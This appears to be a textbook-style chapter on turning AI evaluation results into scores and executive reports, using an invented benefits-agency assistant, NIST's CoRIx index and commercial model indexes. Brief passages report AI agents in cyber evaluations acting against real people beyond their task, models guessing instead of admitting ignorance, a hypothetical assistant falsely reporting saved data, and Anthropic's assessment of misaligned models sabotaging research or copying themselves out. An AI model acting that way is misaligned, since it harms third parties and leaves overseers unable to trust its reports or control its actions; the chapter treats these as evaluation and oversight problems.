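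AISI's response to an incident of its own shows how to pause work with clear conditions for resuming it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most evaluation activity. Because it had published its conditions in advance, outsiders could compare its actions with its commitments.

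## Combining many results into a few numbers

After a few months of testing and monitoring, the benefits agency has thousands of marked answers, attack logs, database checks and interviews. The director has to decide which of three vendors' assistants to keep, and wants a score for each. (All figures for the assistants are invented.)

Turning the records into a score takes four steps: choosing which qualities to measure, putting the results on a common scale, weighting them and summarising them. Each step involves a value judgement that nobody can work out from the final number.

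### Four choices behind a score

#### Constructs

Two organisations can use the same word, such as "safety", for different constructs (the qualities they set out to measure). *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduces a Safety Index that covers how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm calls the index a first step. It also mentions recent incidents in which models pursued a goal with harmful side effects, but refusal tests don't measure that behaviour. An assistant could also score well on the index and still tell claimants that it had saved addresses when it had lost them.

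A single measure can also combine opposite faults. In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) counted a guardrail violation if an application either released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. If the benefits agency did the same, an assistant that told claimants about other people's claims could get the same score as one that refused to discuss claimants' own claims with them, even though developers would have to fix the two in opposite ways.

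#### A common scale

The agency can't add a percentage of correct answers to a number of seconds. A common solution is to choose a worst and a best value for each measure and convert every result to its position between them:

score = 100 × (result − worst) / (best − worst)

When accuracy is scored from 0% to 100%, assistants at 96% and 94% are two points apart. If the agency decides that anything below 90% is worthless and makes 90% the bottom of the scale, the same assistants score 60 and 40. Accuracy now has ten times as much influence on the final score, although its official weight hasn't changed.

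Artificial Analysis has to make this choice for its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of language models. One of them, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, which measures relative strength from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 90 Elo points therefore adds 4.5 points to the test's score out of 100 and, because the test has a weight of 15%, about 0.7 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double both increases.

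Someone also has to decide which end of each scale is better. For example, NIST asked testers to rate applications from "machinelike" to "humanlike". A humanlike manner may make an assistant easier to use, but it may also lead people to trust it too much. NIST left this rating out of its pilot index, though it did count dialogue that trained annotators judged unnatural as a risk.

#### Weights

Weights can reflect how often something happens or how much harm it does, and the two can rank failures in opposite orders. Suppose the assistant gives 500 people a month the wrong opening hours and sends five people's letters to a fraudster. By number of cases, the opening hours matter 100 times as much. If the director thinks one stolen letter does as much harm as 200 wasted journeys, the letters account for two thirds of the total harm. Testing can't determine the figure of 200, so the director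 should ask claimants and record who chose it.

Artificial Analysis weights the abilities in its indexes for particular professions by how often each appears in the profession's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, multi-step office work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. Weighting by frequency makes sense for choosing a general office tool, but it works poorly for a system whose rare mistakes cost people their income.

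Equal weights are also a choice. If three of five robustness measures concern misspellings, equal weights make spelling 60% of the robustness score, and there may be three such measures only because misspelled questions are easy to produce.

#### The summary rule

The last step is to choose a rule that turns the weighted results into one number. People often use an average without discussing that choice, but other rules can lead to a different purchase.

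### Three vendors and five rules

Each of the three assistants has a score out of 100 for each quality. The security score is the share of attacks that failed. The last column gives the lowest score the agency will accept.

| Quality | Vendor X | Vendor Y | Vendor Z | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 98 | 84 | 92 | 90 |
| Reliability | 94 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| Robustness | 92 | 82 | 84 | 80 |
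| Security | 56 | 81 | 70 | 65 |

The five rules produce three different winners.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85.0 | 82.5 | 84.0 | X |
| Weighted mean (security 40%, the others 20% each) | 79.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | Y |
| Minimum | 56 | 81 | 70 | Y |
| Geometric mean | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.5 | Z |
| Pass all requirements | Fail | Fail | Pass | Z |

**Mean and weighted mean.** With either rule, a strength can make up for a weakness. Vendor X wins on the mean although 44% of attacks on its assistant succeed. The weighted mean limits this only if security has enough weight. With the other three qualities weighted equally, X wins when security counts for less than 30%, Z wins between 30% and about 34%, and Y wins above that. The agency should do this calculation before its managers argue about weights, because if one vendor wins under every weighting they would defend,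 they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

Using the **minimum** as the overall score prevents any trade-off, but it ignores most of the evidence. Vendor Y could raise its functionality from 84 to 99 and its score would still be 81. The result also depends heavily on which test is hardest. If the agency hired better attackers, all three scores could fall without any change to the assistants. For scores that measure risk, where higher is worse, the equivalent rule is the maximum.

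**Geometric mean.** To calculate it, the agency multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root:

( *x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub> × … × *x<sub>n</sub>* )<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Low scores count for more than in an ordinary mean. For vendor X, a small improvement in security raises the score 1.75 times as much as an equal improvement in functionality (98/56), and a zero for any quality makes the whole score zero. The rule is misleading, however, if the agency applies it to failure rates instead of success rates. X then gets 8.1, Z 14.0 and Y 17.5. Lower is now better, so X wins easily, because its 2% failure rate for functionality pulls the product down despite its 44% failure rate for security.

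A **pass-all** rule suits requirements that the agency will not trade off, but the result depends on where it sets the thresholds. If it required 80 for every quality, only Y would pass. The rule also treats a narrow miss the same as a severe failure.

Evaluators can also apply a pass-all rule to single tasks, which can give the same work a much lower score. AutomationBench-AA, another test in the Intelligence Index, has models carry out office workflows in simulated business software. A model scores zero on a task if it breaks any guardrail, and otherwise earns the share of objectives it completed. Artificial Analysis reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way but completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of workflows. The second figure matters more to an office that has to redo any unfinished workflow from the start.

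The gap can be even wider when tasks have many criteria. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or almost 13 per task. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met 91% of them would pass only about 30% of the tasks.

The agency can first reject any assistant that misses a requirement, then use a weighted mean to choose among the rest. With these figures, only Z remains, so the weights don't affect the choice.

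### Measurement trees

An overall score can be reported together with the results it summarises. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines a measurement tree as a metric in which each node summarises the nodes directly below it, using a rule the evaluator chooses. The individual results are the leaves and the overall score is the root. The director could start at the root, see that security is the weak branch, and follow it down to the attacks that succeeded.

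A tree groups the data hierarchically, and each node has a function that summarizes its group. Different nodes can have different functions, so the agency could average caseworkers' marks but take the worst result among security tests. A node can also hold a category or a written summary instead of a number.

How results are grouped affects the final score as much as the function used to combine them. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate possible trees with four results, 1, 3, 2 and 2. If an evaluator groups them as (1, 3) and (2, 2) and takes means at every level, both groups average 2, and so does the root. If the groups are (1) and (3, 2, 2), the averages are 1 and 2.33, and the root is 1.67, because the 1 has half the weight instead of a quarter. With the first grouping and maximums instead of means, the root is 3.

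Evaluators can also represent existing benchmarks as trees. Greenberg and colleagues do this for HELM, a large set of language-model tests. HELM uses a "mean win rate", the average share of other models that a model beats, so adding a weak competitor can raise an unchanged model's score.

#### When one tree ranks above another

Two trees are comparable under Greenberg and colleagues' definition if they have the same shape and the same summary functions, and if the values at each node have an order. For trees *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>:

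*M*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *M*<sub>2</sub> if and only if *F*<sub>1,*k*</sub> ≤ *F*<sub>2,*k*</sub> at every node *k*

*F*<sub>1,*k*</sub> is the value at node *k* in the first tree. One system therefore ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every node. This is a partial ordering, so some pairs of systems can't be ranked against each other.

None of the agency's three vendors ranks above another, because in each pair the vendor with better security is worse at something else. A fourth vendor with scores of 90, 88, 83 and 66 would rank below Z, which is better on all four. If the summary functions are means or maximums, the agency needs to check only the lowest nodes, because a system that is at least as good at all of them can't be worse at any higher node. However, a better overall score doesn't show that a system is better at every node.

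Such clear results are rare. If two assistants were equally likely to lead on each of ten independent measures, the chance that one of them would lead on all ten would be 2 × 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.2%. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, so the chance is usually higher, but the agency will often find that no vendor leads on every measure. It then has to decide which measures it is willing to accept a worse result on. The ordering still helps because the agency can, without discussing weights, drop any vendor that another one beats on every measure.

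The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it covers every node, including the individual results, and two assistants tested by different claimants have no matching individual results. The agency would have to start one level up, with averages for each question or type of attack.

### NIST's Contextual Robustness Index

NIST used measurement trees in the ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three invented uses: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. Testers examined the applications through model testing, red teaming and field testing. Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, and human testers filled in questionnaires.

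The resulting measure is the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The pilot measured only the risk that an application was not valid or reliable. When NIST introduced the index in slides, it planned to cover all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its risk framework, including safety and fairness. A pilot score is not a measure of resistance to attack or of robustness alone, even though attack results contribute to it.

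#### Recalculating the scores

NIST published example scores for three applications. The last row below shows what an average of the three tests would have given.

| Score (higher is worse) | Application A: travel | Application B: television | Application C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
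| Overall CoRIx score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average instead of maximum | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each combines a different application with a different task. Application C may score higher than application A because planning a meal for someone with an allergy is harder than planning a trip to Baltimore. The table therefore illustrates the calculation but can't be used to tell which application is best.

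Under Greenberg and colleagues' rules for combining scores, the lower levels use means, with medians for some of the field-test data, and the top level takes the maximum. These rules reproduce the upper scores in NIST's table to within rounding. For application A, annotators' labels in red teaming average 3.52 and the red teamers' own answers average 2.24, which gives a mean of 2.88. This is higher than the scores for the other two kinds of testing, so it becomes the overall score.

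Taking the maximum prevents good results in two kinds of testing from cancelling out a bad result in the third, which makes the rule useful for a warning. But better results in model testing or field testing would not have changed application A's overall score.

#### A score of 7.41 that vanished

Application A's worst single item was superfluous information, which annotators rated 7.41 in field testing. The mean of their seven field-test items was 3.06, and averaging that with the field testers' more favourable answers (1.67) lowered the field-testing score to 2.36. Under the maximum rule, the higher red-team score of 2.88 became the overall score. The overall score would still have been 2.88 if annotators had given superfluous information the worst possible rating of 10.

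That item may not reveal much about application A, however. Applications B and C both scored 7.42 on it, and in red teaming all three applications scored 4.69. Such similar results for three different tasks suggest that the rating scale or the annotators' habits may have influenced the score. The evidence was also thin, with only 65 annotations in the whole content quality category, compared with 964 for risks and guardrails, but the mean gives each item the same weight. Someone who saw only the overall score would not see the 7.41 and so could not question it.

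#### How a median changed another score

Field testers of application B answered five questions that count towards its score. The converted risk scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00, with a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean instead of the median would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have had the highest score, and the overall result would have been 3.55.

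The zero came from the question about whether the application had revealed spoilers, which was the main thing it had to avoid. With the median, any answer from 0 to 5 would have given the same result. Annotators were less favourable and gave guardrail violations in the same field tests a risk score of 3.26. A director would probably want to know that users and annotators disagreed, but the overall score of 4.29 doesn't show it.

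#### How to count missing answers

How an evaluator treats judgements with no clear answer can also change a score. Of the 964 initial annotations about guardrails, 185 recorded a violation, 445 recorded none and 111 recorded that the annotator could not tell. The other 223 had no verdict because the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the previous question. The violation rate is 29% among clear verdicts and 19% among all annotations. Neither rate is plainly wrong, so an evaluator should choose between them before seeing the data and report how many judgements were missing.

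#### What the detail makes possible

Application C's score comes entirely from model testing, where annotators saw serious problems that field testers mostly didn't report. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed the problems, the model may have handled scripted prompts poorly, or the scripts may not have resembled real use. They also note that the high scores rest on small samples. NIST's script for the meal planner had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. A developer should investigate before rebuilding the model, and can do so only because the tree shows where the 6.30 came from.

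Readers can also use the lower levels to catch mistakes. In an example on NIST's slides, two annotators rate an item 4 and 3, but the slide gives their average as 4.5 out of 5, which no weighting could produce. The mistake doesn't affect the example's final score, because the maximum comes from another branch, so readers who saw only that score couldn't have found it.

NIST does not offer CoRIx as a grade for products. Its *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, so a vendor that advertised a low CoRIx score as government approval would be misusing it.

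### What a high index score can leave out

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the Intelligence Index when OpenAI released it in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports a 59% "hallucination rate" at the model's highest reasoning effort, which is how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. This rate could matter more than the overall rank to the benefits agency, whose assistant should pass difficult cases to a caseworker.

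The index gives this behaviour a weight of only 5%, so it adds from 0 points for a model that always guesses to 5 for one that never does. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2 of its 62 points this way (5 × 0.41). If it had guessed every time, it would still have scored about 60, level with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The test's low weight in the index can also hide a decline. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A rise of 8 percentage points in that rate lowers a model's index score by only 0.4 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score still rose by 5 points. The firm may have revised the test between the two measurements, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

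GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside it, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on the firm's index of coding agents. The drop came mainly from a test of answering questions about code, in which the new model left out important facts more often. A buyer could call the same update an improvement or a decline, depending on which index they quoted.

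#### The component can mislead too

A hallucination rate alone is also a poor basis for choosing a model. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve that rate just by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however many there are.

A model with a lower rate can also give more wrong answers overall, because the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest, which is 12% of all questions. Another answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to only 25% of the rest, but that is 15% of all questions. The agency should look at correct answers, wrong answers and refusals together.

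#### When the formula changes

A model's index score can change when the index is revised, even if the model stays the same. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026). Six days later, both models scored 53. Artificial Analysis had revised the index twice in between, and the second revision added two tests on which GPT-6 Astra did better. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 57 on the current version.

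In the first revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test because leading models were already scoring close to the maximum. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train for the index. The second revision raised this share to 45%. But an executive who plotted 61, 53 and 57 would see a fall and a recovery that never happened. Anyone who tracks an index over time should record its version and recalculate old scores when the formula changes.

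### When a single score is useful

NIST's Mark Przybocki says in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance.

A buyer can choose only one assistant, so it has to weigh each candidate's strengths against its weaknesses. If the agency refuses to calculate an overall score, its managers will do this in their heads, perhaps differently for each vendor. A published formula can be crude, but it lets a losing vendor or a claimants' group see that security counted for 20% and argue that it should have counted for 40%, which they couldn't do if the weights were never written down.

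Single scores also help people see trends. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of every other model for about a year from March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, which lasted less than a third as long. One benchmark could hardly support this comparison, because a test hard enough for today's models would have been nearly impossible for those of 2023. Epoch also publishes a confidence interval with each score, so readers can tell whether a lead may be due to chance.

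Artificial Analysis makes a similar case for its own index. It acknowledges that the score has limitations and may not apply to every use, but considers it the most useful summary available for comparing language models. This is a reasonable argument for using the index to draw up a shortlist. The agency could pick the ten highest-scoring models it can afford from about 50 and test those on its own benefit questions. Using the index to make the final choice would be a mistake, because none of the index's nine tests includes the agency's rules or address tool.

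A single score is also safer for tracking one system over time than for comparing different systems. If the agency uses the same tests, weights and rule every month, a sudden fall from 84 to 78 is a good reason to check the components, even if the score is hard to interpret on its own. A steady score is less informative, because better functionality could offset worse security.

### Problems that NIST has not solved

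NIST's pilot report lists several improvements still needed to the index. One is weighting, because the index weighted every item equally only as a starting point, without establishing which items matter most. NIST also wants better ways to summarise different kinds of data, such as annotators' labels and users' opinions, and to assess robustness in a wider range of settings. Greenberg and colleagues add that questionnaires need more consistent scales and directions, and that nobody has yet formally validated the index. A lower score may therefore not mean that an application causes fewer problems in real use.

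Another weakness of the pilot was that NIST decided which questions belonged to which construct only after testing had finished. Evaluators who do this can be influenced by the answers, even if they don't intend to be. NIST now plans to match questions to constructs as it writes the questions.

The largest gap is that the pilot scores have no error bars. This is one reason Greenberg and colleagues refuse to rank the models and consider trees better suited to describing a system than to comparing two. If each quality score for the agency's vendors has an independent error bar of ±3 points, the average of four scores has one of ±1.5, and the difference between two such averages has one of about ±2.1. Vendor X's one-point lead over Z could then easily be chance.

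The maximum also tends to select whichever result chance has pushed up. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 in each of three kinds of testing, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over many repetitions, the mean of the three results would average 3, but the maximum would average about 3.85. Adding a fourth test could raise the maximum but never lower it, so an application can look riskier just because people tested it more.

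Greenberg and colleagues are considering several remedies, including bootstrapping. The agency could draw a random sample from its existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the whole tree. After several thousand rounds, the spread of the overall scores would show how much they depend on which results the agency happened to collect. It should sample testers and keep each tester's answers together, because 20 answers from one claimant are weaker evidence than one answer from each of 20 claimants. Bootstrapping wouldn't remove the maximum's upward bias, and it can't add claimants the agency never tested.

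## Reporting security and robustness to executives

Once the agency has chosen an assistant, the director of the benefits service gets a monthly report on it. (All figures for the assistant are still invented.) The director uses the report to decide whether to release a new version, restrict what the assistant can do, fund a repair, accept a risk for a fixed period or withdraw the service. A measure belongs in the report only if some value of it would change one of these decisions.

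Staff can check whether a measure belongs in the director's report by writing down what the director would do at a good value and at a bad one. If an attack on the address tool succeeds, the director will switch the tool off, so attack results belong in the report. Developers track the average length of the assistant's answers because a sudden change may mean the vendor has altered the model. The director would do the same thing whether the average was 80 words or 120, so answer length should be reported only to the developers.

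*Beyond the Data Dump* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, reports that without such a check, managers who ask whether the organisation is all right receive statistics about software patches. IDC recommends separate measures for operations staff, managers and the board, with six to ten for the board. IDC, which sells research to the technology industry, also urges organisations to buy software that produces these measures, but the agency can separate its measures without buying anything.

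### Activity, control, exposure and outcome

Measures of AI security and robustness fall into four types, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Type | Example | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Number of tests run | Whether testers are working | Repeating easy tests raises it |
| Control | Share of live versions tested within 30 days | Whether staff follow the agency's rules | A quick, shallow test counts as much as a thorough one, and unlisted systems don't count at all |
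| Exposure | Number of systems able to take irreversible actions | How much damage a failure could do | A system that can delete one draft counts the same as one that can pay out money |
| Outcome | Number of confirmed harmful failures | Whether people came to harm | It falls when staff stop looking |

The denominator of a control measure matters as much as the result. If the agency lists 20 live versions of its AI systems and has tested 19 of them in the past 30 days, it will report 95%. But if other offices use five more live versions that nobody has listed or tested, the true figure is 19 out of 25, or 76%.

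Claimants care most about outcomes, but a count of confirmed failures depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's count of break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests rose from three to four without a new incident, because its first search had missed some records. Anthropic also excluded a separate test by the UK's AISI, which it planned to examine later. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An executive who asked for the number of incidents in September would have been told four, without counting any of those nine runs.

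### What ISACA and Gartner recommend

ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, describes a board that was reassured by a slide headed "Open vulnerabilities: down 18%". An attacker then got in with a stolen login. The number of open vulnerabilities can fall because someone changed a scanner's settings, stopped scanning a troublesome network or fixed a thousand minor faults. ISACA suggests giving the board five lines instead, which the table applies to the assistant.

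| ISACA's line | On the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| Confirmed weaknesses that attackers can reach and that affect the most important systems | Ways in which a fraudster could change a stranger's address today |
| Time to contain a weakness that attackers are using | Hours from the first alarm until someone switches off the address tool |
| Attack routes into important systems: how many staff found, and how many they closed with proof | Routes to the claims database that testers found, and the share that failed when they attacked again |
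| Share of fixes confirmed in the system itself | Fixes that passed a re-test, as opposed to tickets marked "closed" |
| Exceptions to the rules, with their age, end date and substitute protection | Overridden thresholds that are still in force |

Executives would see the figures weekly and the board monthly. Staff would have to escalate the problem after certain changes, such as a fall in the share of confirmed fixes. ISACA also wants the report to show what the organisation can't measure.

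The five lines suit software vulnerabilities better than AI. If the assistant misinforms a thousand claimants and no attacker is involved, none of the lines will change.

In *Use Outcome-Driven Metrics to Mediate GenAI Risks*, the research and advisory firm Gartner recommends measures that connect spending on protection with its results for the organisation. The measures fall into six categories: assessment of each use, data readiness, application security, quality assurance, suppliers, and staff training. Gartner argues that executives can learn little from such a measure until they have agreed on a level of protection and its cost, in what it calls a protection-level agreement.

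For example, caseworkers could phone claimants to confirm changes of address. At six minutes a call, confirming all 5,000 changes a month would take 500 hours. Confirming only the riskiest fifth would take 100. Suppose fraudsters attempt ten changes a month, and the full check would stop nine of them while the smaller one would stop seven. The director then has to decide whether preventing two more thefts a month is worth another 400 hours of caseworkers' time, which is much easier than deciding whether fraud risk is "medium".

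Gartner has a commercial interest, since its article asks readers for their contact details and promotes the firm's advisory service and framework for managing AI. The article names categories but few measures, and "staff training" could easily become a count of people who attended a course. ISACA supplies measures but no acceptable levels, so an agency can combine ISACA's short list with Gartner's agreed levels. Neither organisation offers data showing that boards make better decisions with its method.

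### A one-page report for the assistant

The following report covers October.

| Measure and definition | Result | 95% interval | Earlier results | Threshold | Owner and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice:** share of random live conversations that caseworkers mark correct | 573 of 600 (95.5%) | 93.5% to 96.9% | August 96.2%, September 95.8% | Below 95% | Head of the advice team has another 600 marked; if the combined result is below 95%, sends the weakest topic to caseworkers |
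| **Consistent advice:** share of test questions answered correctly in all five runs | 372 of 400 (93%) | 90.1% to 95.1% | August 93%, September 92% | Below 90% | Lead developer holds all updates until the cause is known |
| **Difficult messages:** share correct in the hardest condition tested, now two questions in one message | 344 of 400 (86%) | 82.3% to 89.1% | August 80%, September 81% | Below 85% | Lead developer sends such messages to caseworkers |
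| **Successful attacks:** test accounts on which testers changed the address without a valid code | 0 of 300; two testers, ten days, up to 20 attempts per account | 0% to 1.0%, for similar attacks | None in April or July, with the same effort | One | Director switches off the address tool the same day |
| **Unwanted address changes:** share of claimants reached by phone whose new address is wrong or who never asked for it | 1 of 300 (0.3%) | 0.1% to 1.9% | August none, September 1 | Three in a month | Head of the fraud team has caseworkers confirm every change |
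| **Changes tested before use:** share of edits to the assistant that passed the required tests first | 22 of 23 (96%) | None, because staff counted every change | August and September 100% | Any untested change | Lead developer reverses it the same day and reports the cause |

Three lines follow the table:

- **What the assistant can do:** change any claimant's address without a caseworker's approval. This has not changed since March.
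- **Not measured:** claimants who wrongly believe they don't qualify and never return; attacks hidden in documents that the assistant reads; conversations in languages other than English; and 90 claimants who didn't answer the phone.
- **Decision needed:** whether the assistant may again answer messages that contain two questions.

Caseworkers have handled these double questions since August, when the assistant scored below the 85% threshold on them. It now scores 86%, but the interval still extends below 85%. The live figure for correct advice excludes these messages, which make up 5% of the total. If the assistant answered them too, its expected accuracy would be 0.95 × 95.5% + 0.05 × 86%, or about 95.0%, leaving no margin above the 95% threshold. The director could reasonably ask for a test with 400 new double questions before deciding.

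The interval for unwanted address changes is wide. At 5,000 changes a month, it corresponds to between about 3 and 93 people. Getting a more precise figure means paying for more phone calls, and the report gives the director enough information to decide whether that is worthwhile.

### The same month on a misleading slide

An honest team could summarise the same month in a much more comfortable way. Every figure in the left column below is accurate.

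| Line on the slide | What it concealed |
|---|---|
| Overall status: green | One threshold had been crossed, and the director had a decision to make |
| 12,400 tests run, up 38% | Most of the increase came from running the nightly questions twice |
| 97% of tests passed | The 56 wrong answers to double questions lower this figure by less than half a point |
| 100% of attacks blocked | Testers only typed messages; nobody hid instructions in a document |
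| Complaints down 30% | They fell from 20 to 14, but people whose letters go elsewhere may not know that anything is wrong |
| 96% of changes tested | The plan allows no untested changes |

The slide leaves out the wrong address that caseworkers found by phone, because the team had no line for it. It also names no owners, so a worried director wouldn't know whom to ask. The most damaging omission is a list of what nobody measured. Without it, "100% of attacks blocked" seems to cover all attacks.

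### Colours and risk matrices

Reporting a measurement as a traffic-light colour hides its uncertainty and its distance from the threshold. If the agency colours correct advice green at 95% or above and amber below, October's result is green. But an assistant whose true accuracy stayed at 95.5% would be rated amber in about a quarter of months because of which 600 conversations caseworkers sampled. Executives may then praise or blame people for changes in colour that are due to chance.

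Colours work better when they stand for an action. Red, printed beside the result and its interval, could mean that the result has crossed its threshold and the owner must act. Grey could mean "not measured", so that a missing test doesn't look like a good result.

Many organisations also plot risks on a grid of likelihood against impact and colour each cell by priority. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the colours often can't reflect the true size of the risks, although people widely assume that they do (Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, 2009).

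#### Cox's argument

Cox measures a risk by its likelihood multiplied by its impact, and asks what a grid would need to do to represent that quantity sensibly. There are three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
- A tiny increase in likelihood or impact never moves a risk straight from green to red.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as the cells allow.

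If a grid with at least three colours meets these conditions, every cell in the lowest-likelihood column and in the lowest-impact row must be green. Even such a grid ranks some risks in the wrong order. In a three-by-three grid with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided into equal thirds, a risk with a likelihood of 0.32 and an impact of 0.95 is green, while one with 0.35 for both is yellow. The green risk has an expected harm of about 0.30 and the yellow one about 0.12.

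The problem is worst when frequent failures tend to be minor and severe ones rare, which is true of many services, including the assistant. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two grid divides each scale at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 rates "medium" because one value is in the upper half. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 rates "low", although its expected harm is four times as large (0.14 compared with 0.035). Every "medium" risk in this example has a lower expected harm than every "low" one, so a manager who followed the grid would do worse than one who chose at random.

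Cox also found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many of the other pairs get the same rating. If "10 to 100 wrong addresses a month" is a single cell, a reduction from 90 to 15 doesn't change the colour, but a reduction from 101 to 99 may improve it.

#### Replies to Cox

Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, but did not call for abolishing them. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends them as a way to keep a workshop on track, focus attention on the highest priorities and summarise complicated information, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In another article, Talbot objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices without the information people put into them, which isn't how organisations use them.

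Two managers will agree more often if "likely" is defined as "at least ten times a month". But clear definitions can't prevent the ranking errors in Cox's examples, which come from sorting continuous quantities into a few cells and occur even though the likelihood and impact are known exactly. A better objection to Cox is that he judges a grid by expected harm. An agency may deliberately give a catastrophe more weight than its expected harm would justify, in which case it should state that preference openly.

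Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, suggests that people debating whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 should instead spend the time mapping possible accidents and checking the most important safeguards. For the assistant, this would mean testing whether the address tool rejects every request without a valid code. The agency could still use a grid in a workshop to decide what to test first, but its report to the director should give the measured results.

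### When testers try less

Targets can spoil any measure (Goodhart's law), and security measures are especially vulnerable because finding nothing looks like success. Suppose the agency promises its security manager a bonus if testers find fewer weaknesses in the assistant. The assistant has 20 weaknesses, and the testers have a 9% chance of finding each one on any given day. In *t* days, they can expect to find:

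20 × (1 − 0.91<sup>*t*</sup>)

That comes to about 12 weaknesses in ten days and 5 in three days. If the manager cuts the test from ten days to three, the number found will fall by more than half, even though developers have fixed nothing. This can happen without anyone lying, because the manager may sincerely believe that a shorter test is more efficient, or may replace a difficult tester with one who works from a public list of attacks.

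Other security metrics have similar problems. ISACA reports that when managers reward teams for closing tickets on time, staff dispute how severe a fault is, rename it or split it into several tickets.

The agency can make this harder by reporting the effort beside the result, as its one-page report does for attacks. Planted weaknesses can also reveal reduced effort, in addition to checking testers' skill. If the agency plants ten weaknesses of similar difficulty, the testers should find about six in ten days but only two or three in three days, so the lower count would expose a less thorough test even though the headline result had improved.

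A measure can distort behaviour even when nobody is trying to game it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company is likely to manage what it knows it will measure.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

AI companies also reduce long assessments to single words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. One part assesses the risk that a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe, for example by altering safety research results or copying itself onto outside computers. Anthropic rated this risk "low", based on eight claims.

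| What Anthropic assessed | Its judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to act without oversight noticing | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment that appears in many situations and nobody has discovered | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
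| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The list of possible routes to catastrophe is good enough | Yes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody creates deliberately | Low |

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision to rate the risk "low" rather than "very low", though he doubts several of the claims. He notes that claim 8 prevents a lower rating anyway, since the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

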